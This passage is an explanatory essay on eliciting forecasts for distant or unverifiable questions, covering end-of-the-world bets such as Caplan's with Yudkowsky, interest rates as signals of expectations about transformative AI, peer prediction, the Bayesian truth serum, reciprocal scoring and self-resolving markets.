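Replacing a ten-year contract with a series of one-year contracts (will the event happen in 2027, and if not, will it happen in 2028?) shortens the wait, but it doesn't give a more precise estimate for an unlikely event unless stakes earn interest. A trader who gives the event a 0.5% chance each year gives it about a 5% chance over ten years. There is still a 4-cent range of prices at which she won't trade a one-year contract, so its price could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4.3 cents. A reader who assumed the same price every year would calculate a ten-year chance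 of between 5% and 36%, the same range as for the single ten-year contract.

Short-term questions help more when they ask about steps toward the distant outcome that might well happen soon. Hanson compares this with doctoral students, who usually can't write a thesis on whether the universe is infinite, so they choose a smaller question that bears on it. Fox suggests milestones for the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself, such as whether a parliament will debate it by a certain year. He also suggests betting on trends such as the price of computing power, though he warns that these may have little to do with the extreme futures he cares about.

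A short question is more informative when its possible answers would lead to more different long-term outlooks. Suppose the long question has a 60% chance of resolving "yes" if the short one resolves "yes", and a 20% chance if the short one resolves "no". If the short question's price is 80 cents, the long question's chance is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. The last column shows the results if the two chances are 42% and 38% instead.

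| Price of the short question | Long question, strong link (60% or 20%) | Long question, weak link (42% or 38%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 28% | 39% |
| 50 cents | 40% | 40% |
| 80 cents | 52% | 41% |

In 1920, geologists could have bet on whether surveyors would detect Greenland moving within ten years. Continents move only a few centimetres a year, too little for the instruments of the time to measure reliably. The bet would have settled on time, but its odds would have been almost no help in judging whether Wegener was right that continents move.

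The link is also a forecast. Nobody can check the 60% and the 20% until the long question resolves, so traders have the same weak incentive to get them right as before. Errors compound when a forecast depends on a chain of steps. If a distant event requires five steps, each with an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the event has a 33% chance. That falls to 24% if the true chance of each step is 75%, and rises to 44% if it is 85%.

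Fox also suggests betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event, for example on next year's price. A trader who thinks today's price is wrong can then collect within a year, but only if next year's traders have noticed the mistake. If she expects them to repeat it, she expects to earn nothing by correcting it now.

### When the winnings would be worthless

Paying interest doesn't make bets on the end of the world informative. A contract that pays if nuclear war destroys civilisation is worth nothing to buyers however likely they think war is, so a price near zero doesn't show what they believe. Hanson thought many people would like such a contract as insurance but few would buy it, because they wouldn't trust the bank to survive. He also expected few bets on the claim that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even from people who believe it.

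Most cases lie in between. Suppose a trader thinks an AI-driven boom has a 50% chance, and a dollar after the boom would be worth w times as much to her as a dollar without one. Ignoring interest, the most she will pay for "yes" is wp/(wp + 1 − p), where p is her probability of a boom. She will pay up to 50 cents at w = 1, 33 cents at w = 0.5 and 9 cents at w = 0.1. A 9-cent price could therefore come from someone who thinks the boom is as likely as not.

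Hanson suggested trading tickets to a survival shelter, which would be worth most when disaster looked close. Fox points out that this covers only disasters in which shelters help, the owner has time to reach one, and the people at the door still honour tickets. The blog Strange Loop Canon considers betting that other people will become alarmed. If the public gradually comes to fear AI, a pessimist can buy options that gain when shares crash and sell them as opinion shifts, though he may go broke first if the shift is slow. If the catastrophe comes without warning, no bet pays, and the blog concludes that the pessimist can stake only his reputation and his time.

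### Paying the pessimist first

Caplan got around this by paying in advance. In January 2017 he gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to destroy humanity. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the pessimist can enjoy the money while there is still time, and the optimist gets back more than he paid if he was right. The world counts as having survived if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface.

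The bet works like a loan. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so each man's willingness to bet depends on what he thinks of that loan as much as on what he thinks of AI. If Caplan could have earned 2% above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have become $129, so he would expect to gain from the bet if he thought the chance of being repaid was above 65%. He could therefore have made the same offer if he believed the chance of doom was 30% and trusted Yudkowsky completely, or if he saw no chance of doom but had some doubt about whether Yudkowsky would be alive and able to pay.

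Yudkowsky's beliefs are just as hard to infer from the bet. If he could have borrowed from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing if the world had ended, so the loan would be better whatever he believed. If he couldn't borrow that cheaply, he might have wanted the $100 even if he had no fear of AI. He also benefits from being right only if he spends the money, because setting aside enough to repay Caplan would tie up more than he received.

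Trust becomes the main difficulty with larger sums, because a pessimist who has spent the money because of his forecast may be unable to repay it. Caplan reports that none of Yudkowsky's many followers had tried to make the same bet until Greg Colbourn accepted one. Their reluctance is weak evidence of what they believe, since they may not have wanted a loan on those terms.

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, runs until the end of 2044. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* says Karnofsky expects AI to transform the economy but doesn't know whether the result will be good or bad. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan judges it plausible that one of several conditions has been true in at least one year, including a fourfold increase in the world's real output. The $5,000 would mean less to Karnofsky after such a boom.

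### Interest rates as a bet on the future

If end-of-the-world bets are really loans, the loan market might already reveal what people expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that it should. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher interest to persuade people to save.

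In a simple textbook formula, the real interest rate (the rate above inflation) is ρ + δ + γg, where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 0.5%, γ is 1, and people expect 1.5% growth and no risk of extinction, the rate is 2%. It would be 10.5% if they expected 10% growth, and 7% if they expected 1.5% growth and a 5% chance of extinction each year.

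In May 2026, bond prices implied a real interest rate of about 2% for the five years starting in 2031, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*. In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

Estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. To test whether this is because investors have come to expect more from AI, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, added up the changes in the estimates over the three-day windows around AI news. Over those days the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen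 and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that bond yields fell around the time of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the paper's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, but bond prices can't be used to tell which. They also can't be used to distinguish extinction from limitless plenty, because investors would have no use for their bonds in either case, as *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) pointed out.

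Rates could also fall when investors become more hopeful. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that faster growth would make American government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return on it. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds an opposing effect, in which households compete to build up wealth before the technology arrives and push rates up well in advance. An observer who doesn't know how strong each effect is can't infer beliefs from rates.

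The market for long bonds is large enough that thin trading isn't a concern, but the distant payoff is still a problem. An investor who is sure that everyone else is underrating AI can bet on higher interest rates, but she profits only if the others change their minds while money still matters.

### What a survey gains and loses

A pollster can ask "What is the chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100?" without setting up a bet or a market. Respondents tie up no money, don't have to trust anyone to pay them, and can give separate answers for extinction and for abundance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a tournament in which people gave probabilities for existential risks and tried to persuade one another. A market on those risks could not have paid anyone for correctly predicting extinction.

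Delayed payment also does less harm in a forecasting survey than in a market. If researchers promise up to $100 in ten years, depending on the Brier score, the reward is worth only $67.60 today, but respondents still earn the most by answering honestly. They put up no stake, so there is no range in which they prefer to stay out, though the researchers have to tie up the money.

Paying for accuracy does not reveal what people believe about catastrophes, however. Respondents who can spend the reward only if the world survives do best to answer 0%, whatever they believe. Similarly, if the reward would be worth a tenth as much after a boom, someone who gives the boom a 50% chance does best to answer 9%, just as she would pay at most 9 cents in the market. For these questions, researchers do better to pay a flat fee now or use one of the methods that reward answers without needing to know the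 outcome.

An unpaid survey then depends on respondents' care and honesty. These may not be enough to produce reliable answers, since the AI researchers' forecasts moved by decades with the wording. Small probabilities are the hardest to get right. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is one in 1,000 but says one in 100 worsens her expected Brier score by 0.00008. Even if a perfect score earned $100 and the money kept its value, reporting ten times the probability she believes would cost her less than a cent.

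## Questions whose answer will never be observed

Hanson doubted that betting could work on subjects such as religion, morals and consciousness, where opinions may never converge. He left open whether the opinion everyone would reach after unlimited study is the truth, but he wanted to reward people for matching it because he could think of no better standard. Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's, so it doesn't have to wait for agreement.

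Many ordinary questions also have answers that nobody will ever see. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, lists as examples side effects that only the patient felt and what would have happened under policies that a government rejected. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, cite the claim that Hillary Clinton would have won in 2016 if Russia had not interfered.

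A market can take bets on what will happen if a government adopts a policy and refund them if it doesn't. But *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) points out that such a market might predict more deaths with a health measure than without it even if the measure works, because governments may adopt it only when many people are dying.

### Paying people for matching

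The simplest method rewards two people for giving the same answer. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a computer game that showed two players the same picture and rewarded them for typing the same label. This was a cheap way to label pictures, but it rewarded players for guessing the common answer. Lehmann notes that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

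Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. It pays a person according to how well her answer predicts somebody else's. Suppose a journal's editor knows that half of the papers he receives are good, and that reviewers like 80% of good papers and 30% of bad ones. A reviewer who likes a paper should think there is a 66% chance that a second reviewer will like it too, and one who dislikes it should think the chance is 41%. So the editor treats "accept" as a forecast of 66% and "reject" as a forecast of 41%, scores the forecast against the second reviewer's verdict, and pays the first reviewer $1 minus the Brier score. If she liked the paper, she expects 78 cents from "accept" and 71 cents from "reject".

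A reviewer does best by being honest as long as the other reviewer is honest. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by departing from it alone. In one of the other equilibria, both reviewers accept every paper. Each then earns 89 cents per paper, and one who starts rejecting the bad ones gets only 65 cents for each rejection.

Alice Gao and colleagues tested this in 2014 with workers on Mechanical Turk, who played a simple version of the game over many rounds and could see what each combination of answers paid. They soon settled on false answers that paid more, while workers on a fixed wage were more truthful. Lehmann thinks the design favoured the fixed wage, because the workers only had to report a signal the researchers had given them. A fixed wage might do worse where finding the answer takes effort.

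### The Bayesian truth serum

The editor has to know how often reviewers like good and bad papers. Drazen Prelec of MIT removed this requirement in 2004 with the Bayesian truth serum, which asks everyone two questions: what is your answer, and what percentage of people will give each answer? An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the share of people who gave it divided by the share that people typically predicted. (The typical prediction is a geometric mean, which averages logarithms.)

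Suppose a survey asks whether octopuses are conscious. If 30% say yes and the typical prediction was that 20% would, everyone who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The other 70% said no, compared with a predicted 80%, so they each score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. People are also scored on how accurate their predictions were, and in the standard version all the scores add up to zero.

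People do best by answering honestly because their own opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose everybody starts out thinking that the share of people who say octopuses are conscious is equally likely to be 60% or 20%. Someone who thinks octopuses are conscious should treat her own view as evidence for the higher share, and so expect 50%. Someone who thinks they aren't should expect 33%. The typical prediction falls between the two, so each of them expects their own view to turn out more common than people predicted.

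| Answer | Score if 60% say yes | Score if 20% say yes | Expected by someone who believes yes | Expected by someone who believes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both do best to answer honestly. This requires that many other people answer honestly, that they all start with the same expectations, and that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it. Religious questions could easily violate the last two conditions. A member of a sect who believes that God has revealed the truth to very few people won't take his own faith as a sign that it is common. If he expects 1% to share it and thinks other people will predict 3%, he expects to lose by admitting it.

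Even when the Bayesian truth serum works, it shows only how many people sincerely believe that octopuses are conscious, not whether they are.

### Promising that honesty pays

Few experiments have tested the scoring itself. Prelec suggested that researchers could simply assure people that they will earn the most by telling the truth, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and objects that the assurance may be false, because it depends on everyone else's honesty. But the assurance does change what people say. Two of the experiments he reviews compared real donations with what people said they would give.

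| Experiment | Real donation | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec (2013), share of earnings given away | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee (2010), share of students voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

In Barrage and Lee's experiment, warning students that people tend to overstate their generosity worked as well as the promise did. A pollster could give that warning without making a claim that might be untrue.

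The best evidence for the scoring comes from another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments. They asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, without telling them that honest answers would score higher. People saw their score after each answer, and they claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names as the survey went on.

The results are mixed for questions closer to Hanson's hard cases. Philipp Schoenegger found in 2023 that the promise changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but it had no effect in a follow-up with different questions. In another experiment, the promise did not change what people said about their own health and well-being.

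The scores can also go wrong. In 2019, a team led by Zhou used the serum to score experts on energy prices. Experts who forecast that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11–25%, or by at least 51%, would have earned high scores, but those who forecast a rise of 26–50% would have scored below zero. Lehmann concludes that the method's assumptions probably didn't hold.

Aurélien Baillon, Cem Peker and Sophie van der Zee tested peer betting, in which people bet on how others will answer. They explained the rewards in full and never told people that honesty was best. People had to say which of two boxes the researchers had secretly chosen, and could do an extra task to see a marble drawn from that box. Those betting on the right answer did the most extra tasks, those betting on one another's answers did fewer, and those on a flat fee did the fewest. Doing more tasks led to better answers. In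 a second study, peer betting raised the number of admitted breaches of infection-control guidance by 10%, which suggests that it also overcame some embarrassment.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to find the right answer to a factual question. Their rule, which MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists as a 2017 paper in *Nature*, picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% wrongly say yes. They expect most people to say the same. Many of those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. If people predict on average that 75% will say yes, the rule picks "no", because 40% gave that answer and the prediction was only 25%.

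The rule works when informed people know both the answer and the usual error. Prelec and colleagues found that it was right more often than a majority vote or a vote weighted by confidence, but Lehmann reports that later studies found little or no improvement over simpler methods. A related technique by Asa Palley and Jack Soll corrects an average for information that everyone shares. It clearly improved estimates of a coin's bias in a laboratory, but cut the error in college basketball forecasts by only about 1%.

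### Predicting another group's answer

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters into groups that can't communicate with each other, and reward each group for how close its median forecast is to another group's. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each group expects the others to aim for the accurate answer, it will naturally aim for it too.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, each of which completed ten forecasting tasks. One group was paid for accuracy, another was paid for predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters, and a control group was paid for neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. Those two groups also spent similar amounts of time on the questions and consulted similar numbers of sources.

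This is good evidence that people will work to predict a group they think is well informed. Lehmann points out that it doesn't test two similar groups predicting each other. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters did this when estimating how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent. Their medians were similar, but nobody could check whether the estimates were right.

Researchers can also use agreement between forecasters to identify good ones before many of their questions have resolved. Pavel Atanasov, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock scored forecasts on open questions against other people's forecasts, and forecasts on resolved questions against the outcome. In data from two past tournaments, these combined scores were better than track records at predicting who would turn out to be skilled, especially when few questions had resolved. The scores based on other people's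 forecasts predicted skill very well in one tournament but hardly at all in the other, and nobody has explained why.

### Tournaments on extinction

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, so organisers can pay them within weeks. This helps with questions about the end of the world, because nobody could collect a reward afterwards. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends using the method for forecasts of long-range scenarios, of how much a proposed safeguard would help, and of which explanations other people will find insightful.

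Karger and Tetlock's team ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants gave their own probabilities, predicted what others would say, and spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%.

A gap like this makes the choice of reference group important. Suppose an expert believes the chance is 6%. She should write 1% if the organisers score her against the superforecasters and 6% if they score her against other experts, though her belief is the same in both cases. So organisers need to ask for her own probability separately, and they can't use the reciprocal score to reward her for stating it honestly.

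There is some evidence that scoring people by how closely they agree with other forecasters can work for small probabilities. Atanasov and colleagues (2025) asked people about unlikely events whose outcomes could later be checked. People were more accurate when they were scored against a combination of other people's forecasts than when they were simply asked, and this scoring helped about as much as scoring them against the outcome.

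### Markets that settle themselves

Peer prediction can also take the form of a market. Srinivasan and colleagues use Hanson's logarithmic rule but replace the real outcome with the last trader's probability. In an ordinary market with b at $100, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 80% gains $47.00 if the event happens and loses $91.63 if it doesn't. In their market, she gets the average of that gain and that loss, weighted by the last trader's probability.

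| Last trader's probability | Her payment |
|---|---|
| 50% | −$22.31 |
| 70% | $5.41 |
| 80% | $19.27 |
| 90% | $33.14 |

A trader earns the most by reporting the probability she expects the last trader to report. If later traders are honest and can see her report, that probability should match her own belief. They may find evidence in either direction, but if she expected their evidence to raise the probability on average, she should already have raised her own estimate.

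But she could also mislead them. She earns more if her report and the last one are both confident and roughly agree than if both are hesitant, so she might exaggerate in the hope that the last report will follow hers. Exaggerating stops being profitable when enough people trade after her, because their own clues together outweigh hers. The organiser therefore ends the market at random, with a small fixed chance after each report, and pays the last k traders a flat fee. This ensures that everyone paid according to the last report has at least k traders after them.

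The number k depends on how good people's clues are. The table applies a formula from Srinivasan and colleagues to traders who each have an independent yes-or-no clue. It shows how many later traders are enough to guarantee that a trader's best guess of the last report is within one point of her own belief.

| How often each clue is right | Later traders needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11 |
| 80% | 21 |
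| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 149 |

If clues are right 70% of the time and an organiser wants about 100 traders, the market would have a 1% chance of ending after each report, and each trader would have a 36% chance of getting only the flat fee. People's clues tend to be weakest on the questions that most need this method, so those questions would need the most traders.

The traders must also share the same starting beliefs and care only about their winnings. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises doubts about both assumptions and notes that the last trader has a lot of power. Bayesian Investor's *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) estimates that if one trader in ten is trying to manipulate the price, there is a one-in-ten chance that a manipulator makes the last report. Averaging several late reports, as Srinivasan and colleagues suggest, would reduce this risk.

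Researchers have tested a simpler design, in which contracts pay the closing price. In Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams's trial, with only six people, trading was very similar in these markets and in ordinary ones. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* reports a later, larger randomised trial in which traders estimated the share of black balls in an urn, each seeing different draws. The two kinds of market were almost equally accurate. But many traders failed a comprehension test on the instructions, so they may not have noticed that the markets differed.

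Christian Slamka and colleagues (2012) compared three self-settling designs with an ordinary market in an experiment with 78 people. The self-settling markets did slightly worse, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions. Lehmann doubts that these traders knew anything about the answers, and if they didn't, the experiment is weak evidence about any design.

*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes another version for open scientific questions. Scientists would trade play money and share their evidence in a chat. A random draw would then pick the winning side, with each side's chance of winning set by its final price. The proposal relies on scientists wanting to win more than they want their own theories to look good.

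### When people agree on the wrong answer

John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a contest in which people win by guessing which faces other people will find prettiest. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams accept that traders in a market that settles itself could likewise guess at one another's guesses and ignore the facts. They reply that share prices usually do follow companies' prospects, although no final event reveals what a share is really worth. They also expect traders to take the question at face value because it is the only thing they all have in front of them, much as Polymarket's token holders are supposed to settle on the truth.

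That reply is convincing for strangers who answer once, but it failed for Gao's workers, who played repeatedly and could see what paid. Designers have tried to make collusion less profitable. In Srinivasan and colleagues' market, people who all repeat the same number earn nothing, because nobody improves on the previous report. Other methods ask many questions and reward two people only if their answers match more often on the same question than on different questions, so giving the same answer to everything earns nothing. No method can detect a group that has agreed to swap "yes" and "no", but the group would have to plan this in advance.

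Better designs don't correct sincere mistakes. Suppose a researcher in 1920 had used reciprocal scoring, which pays each group for predicting the other's answer, on two groups of geologists. Each group would have predicted that the other thought continental drift nearly impossible, and both would have been paid for it. A geologist who privately agreed with Wegener would have earned more by hiding his view.

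The truth serum could have paid a geologist to reveal that he privately found the theory plausible. If 10% of geologists had called it plausible when the typical prediction was that 3% would, each of them would have scored ln(0.10/0.03), or about 1.20, and the others about −0.07. The surprisingly popular rule would also have picked "plausible" as the right answer, but it would have done the same for any false theory with more secret supporters than people expected.

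Critics are right that these methods reward people for matching or predicting one another, which is a poor substitute for rewarding the truth when the whole group shares a mistake. But rewarding the truth is often the wrong comparison, as defenders point out. Lehmann argues that when the answer can't be observed, nobody can offer a bet on it, so researchers should compare these methods with simply asking people. By that standard, reciprocal scoring and peer betting have done well in a few experiments, but peer prediction did badly in Gao's experiment.

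When an answer is expensive but possible to check, a small chance of checking it is enough to reward honest answers. A researcher could ask people how likely each of ten studies is to replicate, then repeat one chosen at random and pay each person according to the Brier score of their forecast for that study. Each person would then do best by reporting what they believe, whatever the others said.

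When nobody can ever check the answer, these methods work best if later participants will know more. Bayesian Investor gives the example of a market opened in 2020 on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The question is still unsettled, but a trader a few years later would have given a better-informed estimate, so traders in 2020 would have had something worth predicting. He expects such markets to be pointless for a question like how many angels can fit on the head of a pin. A market on whether AI will destroy humanity lies in between. Traders may learn a lot about the danger as AI develops, but the price would not reflect the risk of a disaster that came before they learned anything new.
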